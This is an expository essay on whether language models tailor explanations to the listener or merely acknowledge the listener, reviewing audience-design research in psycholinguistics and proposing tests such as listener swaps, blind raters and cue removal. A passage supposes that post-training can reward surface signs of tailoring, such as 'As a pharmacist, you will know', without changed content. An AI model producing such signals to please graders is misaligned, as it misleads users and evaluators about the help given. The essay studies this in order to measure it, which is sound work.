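# Do language models adapt what they say to the listener, or only signal that they have?

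## What adapting to a listener means

Audience design is the shaping of an utterance to fit what its intended listener knows and needs. Suppose a ten-year-old and a pharmacist both ask why antibiotics do not cure a cold. The ten-year-old may not know that there are different kinds of germs. The pharmacist dispenses antibiotics and probably wants something more specific, perhaps an argument to use with a doctor who keeps prescribing them for coughs. An answer that suits one of them would not suit the other, even though the biology is the same. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions like this and often mention who they are. It is not obvious whether a model then changes the explanation or only its tone.

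Here are three replies that a model could give to the pharmacist. A generic reply might run:

> Antibiotics will not help a cold, because colds come from viruses and antibiotics work only against bacteria. It's a good idea to rest, drink plenty of fluids, and see a doctor if you feel worse after a week.

An acknowledging reply puts one sentence in front and changes nothing else:

> As a pharmacist, you will know how often patients ask about this. Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics work only against bacteria, so they will not help. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and see a doctor if you feel worse after a week.

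An adapted reply might run:

> Antibiotics have no target in a rhinovirus. Penicillins stop bacteria from building cell walls, which the virus lacks. Macrolides bind the bacterial 50S ribosomal subunit, but the virus uses the host's ribosomes. Treatment adds side effects and selects for resistance without shortening the cold. Whether to treat secondary bacterial sinusitis is a separate decision.

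The adapted reply includes facts that the generic reply lacks, drops advice that pharmacists give to customers every day, and uses "macrolides" and "50S" without explaining them, which works only if the reader already knows the terms. A change in content like this, made because of the listener, is content adaptation. A model could also change only the wording, replacing "work only against bacteria" with "have no antiviral activity", which would sound more clinical but tell the pharmacist nothing new. The extra sentence in the acknowledging reply is a social signal that shows awareness of who is asking and pays a small compliment. Such a sentence is an acknowledgment, whether or not the content also changes.

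A listener sometimes needs more technical content in simpler wording. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe a speaker's mental picture of a conversation partner, with separate parameters for how much the partner knows about the world and how reliably the partner gets from words to meanings and back. A pharmacist who is still learning English would rate high on knowledge and lower on reliability, and so needs an explanation that includes the ribosomes but uses short sentences. How technical an answer's words are therefore doesn't prove how deep the answer is.

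People may mistake the signal for content partly because they see only one reply. Without the child's reply for comparison, the pharmacist can't see what the model changed. Another reason is how people understand each other in general. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that listeners make a "design assumption", presuming that a speaker chose the utterance so that they, in particular, could work out what it means. In one experiment they describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing next to his much less well-known budget director, David Stockman. When the researcher asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When the researcher asked whether they had any idea at all who this man was, only two of 20 thought the question was about Reagan. The photograph and the words "this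 man" were the same both times, but students chose between the two men based on what the question implied the researcher expected them to know.

Clark and Murphy's argument extends easily to chatbots, though they were not writing about them. The phrase "As a pharmacist, you will know" implies that somebody has considered what pharmacists know. A reader who believes this may assume that everything after it is written for pharmacists, and may even take missing detail for the kind that pharmacists leave unsaid among themselves.

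### Terms from the study of conversation

Researchers use "audience design" for two different things. Clark and Murphy apply it to what an utterance means and refers to. For example, a speaker can say "Aloysius" to someone who knows Aloysius but needs a description for everyone else. Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, applies it to style, including accent and pronunciation. He treats style as essentially a speaker's response to an audience, and says the person addressed influences it more than people who overhear. New Zealand newscasters who read for more than one station from the same studios, for instance, changed their style with the station. Bell draws on research into accommodation, the shift of one speaker's style toward another's. Researchers explain this shift partly as a bid for approval. Speakers who overdo it may seem patronizing or ingratiating to the listener.

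A language model, like a newscaster, can change its style without changing the content. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in conversations between people and language models, the models moved toward their users' style significantly more than the users moved toward the models'. This is good evidence that the models respond to the listener, but it doesn't show whether they explained anything differently.

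To change the content sensibly, a speaker needs some idea of the common ground, which is what the partners both know and take each other to know. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, illustrate why the second part matters with Ann and Bob, who read in the early edition of the newspaper that a certain film is showing at the Roxy. Bob later sees a correction in the late edition and circles it in red. Ann then sees the correction and recognizes Bob's circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. Both now know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. If she asks him whether he has seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will still probably think of the wrong one, because he believes she is relying on the early edition.

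Further twists of the same kind lead to a strict definition. Two people, A and B, mutually know a fact *p* when A knows *p*, B knows *p*, A knows that B knows *p*, B knows that A knows *p*, and so on forever. Nobody can check an endless list in the few seconds that it takes to choose a phrase. Clark and Marshall's answer is that people look for a basis, some state of affairs *G* that meets three conditions:

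1. A and B both have reason to believe that *G* holds.
2. *G* indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe it.
3. *G* indicates to both of them that *p*.

Two people looking at each other across a table with a candle on it have such a basis, and they can talk about the candle without checking further.

Membership of a community can also be a basis for assuming shared knowledge. Clark and Marshall mention a man who announces that he is a psychiatrist. Another psychiatrist who hears this can take for granted whatever all psychiatrists know. The inference assumes that both people belong to the community and that everyone in it knows the fact in question. A language model does not belong to any profession, so the first assumption holds loosely at best. The second carries over better. "I am a pharmacist" is strong evidence that the user knows what a macrolide is, but weaker evidence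 that they know the life cycle of a rhinovirus, which some pharmacists will not have studied since university. A statement like this is a listener cue, meaning anything in the prompt or conversation that indicates who the listener is or what they know.

Common ground also grows during a conversation through grounding, in which people seek and give evidence that the listener has understood what was said. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, say this understanding only has to be good enough for current purposes. They divide each contribution into a presentation, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. That evidence can be an "uh huh" or a relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question. A relevant next turn reveals more about what the listener understood. When Groucho Marx says that he wants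 Chico to meet Mr. Jones, Chico asks where he should meet him, which shows a misunderstanding that a nod would have hidden.

"As a pharmacist" works rather like the nod. It shows that the model registered the cue, but not that the cue changed the explanation. The acknowledgment is still useful. If the user is actually a pharmacy student, or is asking on behalf of a pharmacist, it gives them an assumption to correct, which a generic reply would not. A worried parent may also value a sentence of reassurance. An acknowledgment becomes a problem when a reader or grader mistakes it for evidence that the explanation was adapted.

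The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed a maxim of quantity for how much to say: be as informative as the purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Grice had doubts about the "no more" half, since too much information might just waste time, but he also noted that it can mislead, because hearers may look for a reason for the excess. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, stress that speakers in Grice's account follow the maxim because they are trying to cooperate with the people they address. What the exchange requires therefore depends on who is listening. By that standard, the generic reply gives the pharmacist too little new information and a good deal that is unnecessary.

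Grice separated quantity from manner, which is how a speaker says things, and he left "Be polite" out of his four categories. He drew these divisions for other purposes, but they match the ones between content, wording and social signal fairly well.

The standard account of politeness is Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which draws on a detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a language of southern Mexico) and English. It uses the word broadly, for friendliness as well as formality. The theory rests on face, which eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a set of teaching activities, relates to a person's self-esteem and respect in relation to others, as in "saving face". People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face). Praise serves the first want, and an apologetic "you might want to" serves the second. A politeness marker is any word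 or phrase that manages the social relation in this way. Hedges are harder to classify. The "probably" in "Antibiotics probably won't help" could soften a no or express real doubt, and if it expresses doubt, deleting it changes the content.

### Two hypotheses about language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text it receives before it answers, including the user's question and any instructions from the company that runs the service. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of writing, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers and say which they prefer, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that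 scores language models' answers.

One reason to expect language models to really adapt is that they are trained on medical textbooks, patient leaflets and children's encyclopedias that explain the same facts, so their training data contains many examples of how an explanation changes with its reader. But training can also produce the signs of adaptation without the substance if graders reward those signs. A person or an LLM judge comparing two answers can spot "as a pharmacist" at a glance, but needs effort and some expertise to notice that the facts are the same ones everybody gets.

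The adaptation hypothesis holds that a cue about the listener changes which facts, steps and definitions an answer contains and how much knowledge it assumes. The signaling hypothesis holds that the cue changes the greeting, the tone and perhaps the vocabulary, but leaves the content roughly the same. Suppose someone asks the same question twice, changing only the cue, and then deletes the acknowledgments and politeness markers from both answers. The adaptation hypothesis predicts that the remaining text will still differ in ways that fit the listeners. For example, the answer for a child would explain what a virus is, while the answer for a pharmacist would mention ribosomes instead. The signaling hypothesis predicts that the two answers will contain nearly identical facts.

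The hypotheses also predict different results if the listeners trade answers. If the content fits the listener, the ten-year-old should struggle to follow the pharmacist's answer, and the pharmacist should learn little from the child's. If only the signal differs, each should lose little more than the personal greeting.

Adaptation comes in degrees, so most real cases will probably fall between these descriptions. Wu and Cai's theory includes a "partner weight" for how much a speaker takes the partner into account. An answer can vary in its informational depth, which covers how many distinct facts and mechanisms it gives, how detailed they are, and how much prior knowledge it assumes. Any of these can change a little or a lot, and one can change without the others.

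*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) examines written explanations of a predictive system's output for several audiences. The version for patients was meant to leave out the raw values used in the prediction. Assigning the model a role was enough to change its style measurably, but the patient version still scored 0.650 for its use of those values under one method of extracting them from the text and 0.782 under another. These scores suggest that the role only partly changed the content.

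*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) found that when the prompt mentioned neurodivergence, two models used fewer softeners such as "maybe" and "perhaps" (fewer than 0.5 per turn, down from almost two) and a less effusive tone. They also used more headings and broke tasks into finer steps. Dropping softeners looks like a change of manner, at least where they were not expressing doubt. The finer steps are harder to classify. If a model splits one instruction into three shorter ones, the reader gets the same information in a new layout, but if it spells out a step it would otherwise have skipped, the content has changed.

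Some questions have the same best answer for everyone, so more change is not always better. A ten-year-old and a pharmacist who ask whether they can mix bleach and ammonia should both be told not to, and a model can give them the same warning. A test made up of such questions would make even a model that adapts well look as if it doesn't adapt. The cue about who is asking can also mislead. A pharmacist who asks about colds and antibiotics in order to write a leaflet for customers may be best served by an answer close to the ten-year-old's.

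## How experiments show whether human speakers design for the listener

A speaker can say exactly what a listener needs without thinking about the listener, because what is easy for a speaker is often easy for the listener too. A helpful utterance therefore isn't by itself evidence of audience design. Suppose someone tells a friend the same story twice. The second telling will probably be shorter, which suits the friend, who remembers the first. But the speaker has also told the story before, and practice alone might have made it shorter.

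When two people mutually know a fact, each of them also knows it individually and may use it for that reason alone, so using it doesn't show that they relied on its being shared. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, illustrates this problem with a parable. A saint promises Joseph, an assistant professor, that journals will accept any good paper she has blessed. Joseph asks for her blessing on every good paper he writes, all of them are accepted, and he becomes a follower. But he has never submitted a good paper without a blessing, so his record would be the same if she had no power.

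Keysar applies this argument to the experiment with the photograph of Reagan and Stockman, in which students took "this man" to mean one or the other depending on how the researcher phrased the question. The students themselves knew Reagan better than Stockman, so they could have matched "You know who this man is, don't you?" to the man they knew better, without working out what the researcher could expect them to know. Keysar thinks people probably do use common ground in some form, but he argues that this experiment can't show it because its design doesn't separate what the students knew from what they shared with the researcher.

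To test whether speakers design for the listener, experimenters hold constant what the speaker knows and vary only whether the listener knows it too. If the speaker's words change with what the listener knows, the speaker can't be choosing them only because they are easiest to say.

### Listeners who know less than the speaker

In 1987 the psychologists Isaacs and Clark tested this with postcards of New York. According to Wu and Cai's summary, people describing the scenes used place names alone when they believed the listener was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they did not. The place name was easier for a New Yorker to use in both cases, and replacing it with a description took extra work that benefited only the listener.

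Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus point out in *What's in a Name?* that a speaker who uses a name needs to know both that the partner is familiar with the thing and that the partner knows it by that name. A tourist might recognize the wedge-shaped building on Fifth Avenue from films but not know that it is called the Flatiron. A description gives facts about the building that the name leaves out, so the speakers in this experiment changed the content of what they said and not just the style.

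Fussell and Krauss (1992) used the listener's gender where Isaacs and Clark had used hometown. They first established that their participants expected men to be more familiar with some objects, such as tools, and women with others, such as kitchen utensils. Participants then described these objects for a man or for a woman. Fussell and Krauss predicted that they would give more identifying detail to the listener who seemed less likely to know the object. Keysar approves of the design and credits the study with showing that people accurately estimate what members of different communities know, but he warns that people can have such an estimate and still not use it when they talk. An estimate that is right about a group can also be wrong about a person, for instance if the woman is a carpenter.

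Community membership is only one source of differences in knowledge. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2022) note that speakers also adjust to a specific listener from moment to moment, by considering what that person can see and what the two of them have already said to each other. Testing this requires listeners from the same community who differ only in what they have just heard.

Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, used retold stories to separate the effects of the speaker's practice and the listener's knowledge. Twenty students watched a three-minute Road Runner cartoon and then told the story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Half of them told the first listener twice in a row, and the other half told the second listener in between. The two retellings differ in whether the listener already knows the story, but the speaker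 has practiced before both. The first telling and the retelling to the second listener differ in how much the speaker has practiced, but the story is new to the listener both times.

Galati and Brennan divided the plot into 85 events and coded the transcripts without knowing which listener had heard which version. They also timed words that a speaker had used identically in all three tellings, and asked 40 other students to rate how clearly the speaker had pronounced a sample of these words. The table gives the average differences with 95% confidence intervals. Where the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

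| Measure | Difference between retelling to a newcomer and to someone who had heard the story | Difference between the first telling and retelling to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Events mentioned (percentage points) | 2.48 ± 1.28 | 0.71 ± 1.91 |
| Words per event | 0.87 ± 0.53 | 0.11 ± 0.67 |
| Length of repeated words (milliseconds per syllable) | 1.34 ± 24.89 | 11.91 ± 21.76 |
| Clarity of repeated words (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |

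Speakers told newcomers about two more of the 85 events than they told listeners who already knew the story, and used nearly one more word for each event. Practice alone did not make the stories shorter. The newcomer's version was even slightly more detailed than the first telling, perhaps because a new listener reminded the speakers that somebody needed the information. The instructions may have kept these differences small, since the researchers asked for as much detail as possible every time and told everyone that the listeners would take a memory test.

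The word counts are also useful because they measure content adaptation with most of the acknowledgment taken out. Before counting, Galati and Brennan removed fillers such as "um", the listener's questions, and comments that did not advance the plot. A speaker who began with "You know this one already" and then told the whole story again would have scored as not adapting.

### A dispute about ice picks

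In 1987, Brown and Dell studied whether people retelling a story mention the instrument a character used, such as the weapon in a stabbing. A listener who hears about a stabbing will probably picture a knife, so a considerate speaker would mention an ice pick but leave out a knife. Speakers did appear to do this. But Brown and Dell also compared listeners who needed the information with listeners who already had it, and Keysar reports that speakers behaved the same with both. An ice pick is surprising to the speaker too, and that alone might lead the speaker to mention it.

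Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, objected that the listeners in the earlier work were confederates of the experimenter who had heard the same stories repeatedly. They ran a similar task with listeners who were new to the stories. Only some of these listeners could see a picture of the main action and its instrument. When the listener could not see the picture, speakers were more likely to mention an unusual instrument, to mention it in the same clause as the verb, and to introduce it as something new ("an ice pick" rather than "the ice pick").

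A confederate who has heard a story many times doesn't need to be told any of it, whatever the speaker's instructions are, and speakers may well notice this. The later result therefore seems the better guide to what people do for a listener who really lacks the information. It also weakens the general case that speakers are self-centered, because the earlier experiment was one of the main pieces of evidence for it.

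### Time pressure and grammar

The evidence from Horton and Keysar (1996) is harder to explain away. A speaker and an addressee looked at separate parts of a display. On each trial, a simple shape moved from the speaker's side to the addressee's, sometimes changing on the way, and the speaker had to describe it so that the addressee could tell whether it had changed. The speaker could also see a second shape that invited a comparison, such as a smaller circle. Half of the speakers believed the addressee could see this second shape too, and the other half believed the addressee could not.

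"The larger circle" makes sense when both people can see a smaller one, but "the circle" is more appropriate when only the speaker can see it. According to the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Common Ground*, one study started from the premise that a speaker who fully optimizes for the addressee should use such a modifier only when both people can see the comparison object. Ferreira's (2019) review, *A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production*, reports that speakers under time pressure relatively often made comparisons with a shape they had every reason to think was hidden from the addressee, and did this less when they had more time. The speakers had the right information about their partners in both conditions, so knowing what a listener could see did not guarantee that they used it.

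Speakers do even worse with some choices of grammar. In "The voter believed the presidential candidate was lying," the voter seems to trust the candidate until the last two words, when the reader has to reinterpret the sentence. Adding "that" after "believed" prevents this misreading with almost no effort and doesn't change the meaning. If people design sentences for their listeners, they should add "that" where it prevents a misreading. Ferreira reports that they don't seem to, citing the experiments he and Dell published in 2000, later experiments, and collections of recorded conversation. Two studies of written texts suggest that writers may do better.

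Ferreira's explanation is that the false start appears only in the finished sentence. To avoid it, a speaker would have to put the sentence together, notice the problem, and find a fix that doesn't cause a new one, all while talking. Preventing the listener's brief confusion may not be worth the trouble. Word order also seems to follow the speaker's convenience. *Speaker-centred syntax in dialogue* describes two experiments in which people put things they already knew about early in the sentence, whether or not the listener knew about them. Letting listeners interact more freely in the second experiment made no difference.

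Grammar can also adapt to the listener. Lockridge and Brennan's speakers changed where in the sentence they put the instrument. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2020) distinguish deciding that something is worth mentioning from later choosing how to word it, and point to ample evidence that wording changes as well, with longer and less slurred phrases for information that is new to the listener. Still, a speaker could leave out every optional "that" and choose the facts perfectly. The postcards and the cartoon are therefore more relevant than the voter and the candidate as evidence about whether an explanation contains the right information.

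### How speakers might do it

Psychologists largely agree that speakers adapt to their listeners. They disagree about how, and mostly about how early speakers consider the listener when planning an utterance.

On one view, knowledge of the listener is one of many constraints that shape an utterance from the beginning. The ice-pick experiment fits this view well, because speakers who mention the instrument in the same clause as the verb do not seem to be adding it as an afterthought. Supporters can also explain a failure to adapt. The relevant fact about the listener may have come to mind too late to influence the plan, so the failure doesn't prove that planning always starts out self-centered. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the view difficult to refute unless researchers can measure separately when the fact came to mind.

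Horton and Keysar proposed instead that speakers plan a first draft from their own point of view, check it against what they know of the listener, and revise it if they have time. This explains the effect of time pressure directly. In 2001, Bard and Aylett proposed a related account in which speakers never adjust their pronunciation to the listener but can adjust slower choices, such as whether to say "a" or "the". Part of their evidence came from recordings of people who gave map directions to one partner and then to another. Words were harder to make out when repeated to the second partner, even though that partner had not heard them before, at least when the speaker and listener could not see each other.

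Galati and Brennan replied that those recordings lacked a crucial comparison, the same speaker repeating the same word to the same partner. Without it, nobody can tell whether speakers would have slurred the word even more for someone who had already heard it. The cartoon study included this comparison, and the words sounded clearer when the speaker was addressing a newcomer. Galati and Brennan take this to show that even pronunciation responds to the listener. Their evidence is weaker for pronunciation than for content, though, because the words did not last longer for newcomers, and the difference in clarity was only marginally reliable when tested across words rather than across the people rating them.

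Horton and Gerrig (2005) argued that much of this may be ordinary memory. Seeing a person brings to mind whatever the speaker associates with them. *Is Retrieval Fluency a Heuristic in Audience Design?* (O'Shea, 2017) describes their idea as memory processes serving as a proxy for more complex computations about common ground. In Horton and Gerrig's experiment, some speakers described birds and dogs only to one partner, and fish and frogs only to another. Other speakers described all four kinds of animal to both partners. When everyone later described all four kinds to both, speakers in the first group were better at treating a picture as new when it was new to their current partner. The division by category gave them a memory cue, whereas the other speakers had to remember each combination of picture and partner.

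If this account is right, a speaker can adapt without reasoning about what the listener knows. A language model might do so too. The word "pharmacist" in a prompt might make the model more likely to produce the kind of text pharmacists read, with no separate step that represents what a pharmacist knows. That would still be content adaptation if the cue changed the facts in the answer. It might also cause errors when the association is misleading, for example when a pharmacist asks about a subject outside pharmacy.

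Critics of early audience design reasonably object that no one seems able to keep a detailed, up-to-date record of what every acquaintance knows and consult it several times a second. Galati and Brennan accept this argument but say that speakers rarely need so much information. Often a single yes-or-no fact is enough, such as whether the listener has heard the story. They call this a "one-bit" model. Bilingual people rely on this kind of fact, apparently without effort, when they stick to one language for a monolingual friend. But one bit isn't enough to keep track of particular phrases. One speaker told the first listener that a rock "backfires", told the newcomer that it "ricochets back into him", and then returned to "backfires" for the first listener. Overall, though, there was only modest evidence that people matched their phrasing to their partners. Experiments on how two people settle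 on a name for something test that ability more directly.

In a review, Ferreira tries to explain most of these results by proposing that speakers adapt in two ways. In the fast way, the speaker uses information available before planning starts, such as the fact that the listener is a child, along with habits learned from earlier conversations. In the slow way, the speaker predicts how a possible utterance would affect the listener and changes it if the predicted effect is bad. An experiment in Japanese by Kurumada and Jaeger shows why he thinks both are necessary. Japanese speakers can attach a suffix that marks the object of a verb, or leave it out. They were more likely to include it when saying that a criminal arrested a police officer than when saying that a police officer arrested a criminal. A listener could easily mistake who arrested whom in the unlikely version, but a speaker can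 see that it is unlikely only after considering the event as a whole, which the fast way doesn't allow.

This looks like a sensible compromise, though Ferreira allows that the framework may be wrong. Its two routes are flexible enough that one or the other can explain many results after the fact. The Japanese result is also limited as evidence, because the experimenters varied how likely the event was, not what the listener knew. It shows speakers guarding against a misunderstanding that anybody might have, but not distinguishing one listener from another.

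### What a fair test has to control

A test of any speaker, human or machine, should change only the listener. It also needs a measure of how much the speaker's answers vary when the listener stays the same, which the map recordings lacked. Without it, an answer to a child and an answer to a pharmacist might differ no more than two answers to the same child would. The listeners must also have different needs. A speaker who says the same thing to a knowledgeable confederate and a knowledgeable stranger hasn't failed to adapt, because both need the same information.

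A test of whether speakers design for the listener needs some cases in which extra information is useful and others in which it isn't, because speakers may add detail in both. In 2005 Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers asked people to describe pictures, including one of a flying bat. The same display sometimes included a baseball bat, which made "bat" ambiguous, and sometimes a goat instead. Speakers were poor at avoiding the bare word when it was ambiguous. They used it less often with a real partner than with a hypothetical one, but they did so for both displays. One said "the animal bat with its wings open", which was more detail than the listener needed. A researcher who had tested only the display with two bats might have thought these speakers had spotted the ambiguity, when they were simply making more effort overall.

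Speakers can also sound friendly without helping the listener understand. Wu and Cai review studies of how people talk to babies, pets and foreigners. People raise their pitch and sound more affectionate with both babies and pets, but they pronounce vowels more distinctly for babies and not for pets. With foreigners, they pronounce vowels more distinctly but don't raise their pitch. Someone who measured only affectionate tone would wrongly conclude that people give pets the same help with language as babies. A test of a chatbot's explanations therefore has to score warmth and content separately.

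A speaker may also echo the listener's words without knowing who the listener is. If a pharmacist's question contains "macrolide" and a model's answer does too, the model may just be repeating the term. Wu and Cai describe an experiment that addressed this problem in people who knew two dialects of English. A partner defined a word, and the speaker had to name it. Speakers said "apartment" more often, and "flat" less often, to a partner who sounded American. The effect was no weaker when the definition was written, with no accent to imitate, which suggests that speakers were responding to the person. Tests of language models can take a similar precaution by stating who the user is without using the words that would count as evidence of adaptation.

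The result should hold across many questions as well as many speakers, because a model might adapt only its account of antibiotics. A model also shouldn't get full marks for matching people, who are only moderately good at adapting to a listener. Their adjustments can be small, and they make mistakes when they are in a hurry. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research that people in conversation stop to repair a problem about once every 1.4 minutes, and lists overestimating common ground among the ordinary causes of misunderstanding.

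Human speakers' mistakes are tolerable because people constantly repair them in conversation. Abbaschian also cites evidence that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are talking to an artificial agent, so a chatbot's unsuitable explanation may go uncorrected. A model that adapts only as well as a hurried person could then leave its users more confused than the person would. The model's answer therefore has to suit what the listener knows and needs, even where a human speaker's answer would not.

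## Tests that separate tailoring from acknowledgment

A language model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because practice can't affect its second answer. A researcher can ask a model to explain antibiotics to a child, then start a new conversation and ask for the same explanation for a pharmacist. If any memory feature is off, the model carries nothing over. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ.

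The human experiments suggest four tests. A researcher can swap the listener, ask blind raters who each answer was for, remove listener cues one at a time, or give each listener the answer written for someone else. Only the last test directly measures whether the adaptation helps anybody.

### Swapping the listener

In a listener-swap test, the researcher changes only what the prompt says about the listener, for example from "I am ten years old" to "I am a pharmacist", and keeps the model and its settings the same. The result supports adaptation if answers for different listeners differ more than repeated answers for the same listener, and if the differences are in facts, steps or definitions that suit the listener.

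To separate the effect of the cue from chance, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose comparing many answers to each prompt. Their procedure works for any change to a prompt, and for the child and the pharmacist it might go like this:

1. Collect 20 answers for the child and 20 for the pharmacist.
2. Score how similar the child's answers are to one another. The 190 possible pairs show how much the answers vary when the listener stays the same.
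3. Score how similar each of the child's answers is to each of the pharmacist's, which gives 400 more scores.
4. Calculate how far apart these two collections of scores are, and call the result *T*.
5. Shuffle all 40 answers, deal them into two random groups of 20, and calculate *T* again. Repeat this many times.

If the cue made no difference, the labels "child" and "pharmacist" are arbitrary, and the real *T* should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is

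> (1 + number of shuffles with *T* at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles matched or beat the real *T*, the p-value would be 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Rauba and colleagues score similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" and "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" should have almost the same embedding. But acknowledgments also affect embeddings, so if every answer for the pharmacist opens with "As a pharmacist", the p-value may be tiny even though the explanations are identical. The researcher should therefore delete the acknowledgments before scoring similarity, or compare the facts in the answers directly.

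Rewording a cue without changing its meaning can cause the same problem. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) warn in *Testing for LLM response differences* that a standard test may find a significant difference between the answers to two questions that mean the same thing. "I am a pharmacist" and "I work as a pharmacist" might therefore produce detectably different answers. Researchers can write each cue in several ways to check whether changing the listener affects the answers more than changing the phrasing does.

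A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) illustrates this with language models that play survey respondents. The researchers changed one field of each respondent's profile (gender, role or education) and divided the average shift in the answers by how much that shift varied between respondents. With 100 respondents, rerun noise alone produced about 0.09 on this measure. But a model that shifted every respondent's answers by the same tiny amount would score very highly, so they also compared the shift with the spread of answers among 263 real people. A study of explanations could similarly report how many facts or steps changed, alongside the p-value.

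### Asking blind raters who the answer was for

In this test, the researcher takes answers a model has already written for different listeners, deletes the acknowledgments and politeness markers (but not hedges that express real doubt), and shuffles the edited answers. Raters who haven't seen the prompts then say which listener each answer was for. With two equally common listeners, guessing would be right half the time. Without its opening sentence, the acknowledging reply to the pharmacist is the same as the generic reply, so raters should do no better than guessing. They should easily identify the listener for the reply about ribosomes. Repeating the test with the full answers would show how much raters relied on the deleted phrases.

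*Who Are You Explaining To?* includes a test much like this. Three LLM judges read explanations of a predicted disease risk written for a patient, a clinician and a data scientist, shown in random order, and matched each one to an audience. They made no mistakes in 208 cases, whereas guessing would match a third of the texts correctly. The texts came from a system in which one model role plans the explanation, another writes it and a third reviews it.

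The perfect matching score can't show that the system adapted the content, because the researchers left the style and technical vocabulary in place. By a standard readability formula, the patient texts required about 12 years of schooling and the clinician texts about 17, so a judge could have sorted them by difficulty alone. The system probably did adapt the content, though, because the patient texts left out the patient's raw values altogether and moved risk factors that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the order by an average of 0.62 places.

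The result also depends on who or what does the matching. The same researchers used a classifier that compared each sentence with sentences from patient information pages, clinical papers and data-science papers. It assigned 83–89% of the system's texts to the intended audience. For a model given only a role description in its prompt, the figure was 35–44%, not far above chance. This suggests that assigning a role may do little to adapt the text, although an explanation of a risk score could suit a patient without resembling a web page about diabetes.

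Raters may also match an answer to its listener by recognizing a stereotype. An answer for a ten-year-old that compares every germ to a football player would be easy to match but might not explain anything better. Conversely, raters who know no pharmacology could miss the difference between an answer for a pharmacist and one for a nurse. Later research on automated judges uses prompts for false personalization, which target the related problem of answers that only claim to fit the user.

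### Removing one cue at a time

A real prompt often contains several cues about what the listener knows, such as a student's earlier mistakes, the hints they have read and the steps they got right. To find out whether a model uses a particular cue, a researcher can delete it, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether the answer changes more than it would if the original prompt were rerun.

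In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested language models on 75 tutoring scenarios, each covering 30 seconds of a session. The scenarios came from ten pairs of children and parents who used Lynnette, a program that teaches children to solve equations. The researchers asked the models to suggest what the parent should say next. The full prompt included the current equation, any conversation between parent and child, and five other pieces of information, which the researchers removed one at a time. Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B (a larger model from the same family) and GPT-4o each gave one response to each of the six versions of every scenario, 1,350 responses in all.

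They then turned the responses into embeddings and measured the average distance between each response to a full prompt and its counterpart without the cue. For comparison, they pooled the 150 responses, then paired them at random and measured the average distance 1,000 times. The table gives the effect size, which is how many standard deviations the real distance lay above the average random one, with the p-value in brackets.

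| Information removed | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's correct steps | −1.86 (.997) | 0.19 (.304) | −1.66 (.995) |
| Student's incorrect steps | −1.21 (.904) | **2.36 (.035)** | 0.33 (.293) |
| Suggested next step | −0.75 (.775) | −1.39 (.997) | −1.68 (.999) |
| Hints the student had seen | −1.97 (.999) | −1.88 (.999) | −2.16 (.999) |
| Skills the step requires | −2.00 (.998) | −1.37 (.994) | −1.90 (.998) |

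Only Llama3-70B responded significantly to anything, and it responded only to the student's errors. Borchers and Shou conclude that even the best of these models only marginally matched the adaptivity of a conventional tutoring program.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the comparison was very strict. Random pairing mostly puts together responses about different equations. A response about 4x − 2 = 6 will usually be more like another response about 4x − 2 = 6 than like one about 2x + 1 = 5x + 10, even if removing a cue has changed it. The effect of a cue had to outweigh the differences between problems to be significant, which is probably why so many of the p-values are close to 1. One significant result in fifteen tests could be luck, but the strict comparison makes that less likely. A fairer test would use several responses to every prompt and shuffle them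 only within the same scenario.

Some of the cues were also redundant. A model that can solve 4x − 2 = 6 doesn't need Lynnette to suggest the next step, so removing the suggestion might change nothing, and that wouldn't mean the model had failed to adapt to the student.

Borchers and Shou measured quality separately, with a classifier trained to recognize good tutoring. It rated 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors as good, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B. Llama3-70B, the only model with a detectable reaction to errors, therefore had the lowest score, although the margins of error, 11 to 14 points, overlap. In one scenario, a child had looked at several hints and still couldn't remove the constant from an equation. Llama3-8B wrote, "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x." Open questions like this are good tutoring practice, but this one would suit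 almost any child working on almost any equation.

A distance between embeddings can show that removing a cue changed the response, but not whether the response was better with the cue. Llama3-8B sometimes produced garbled text, including one response that repeated the word "but", and this would register as a large change. Correcting a minus sign might barely register, even though it could be the change the student needed.

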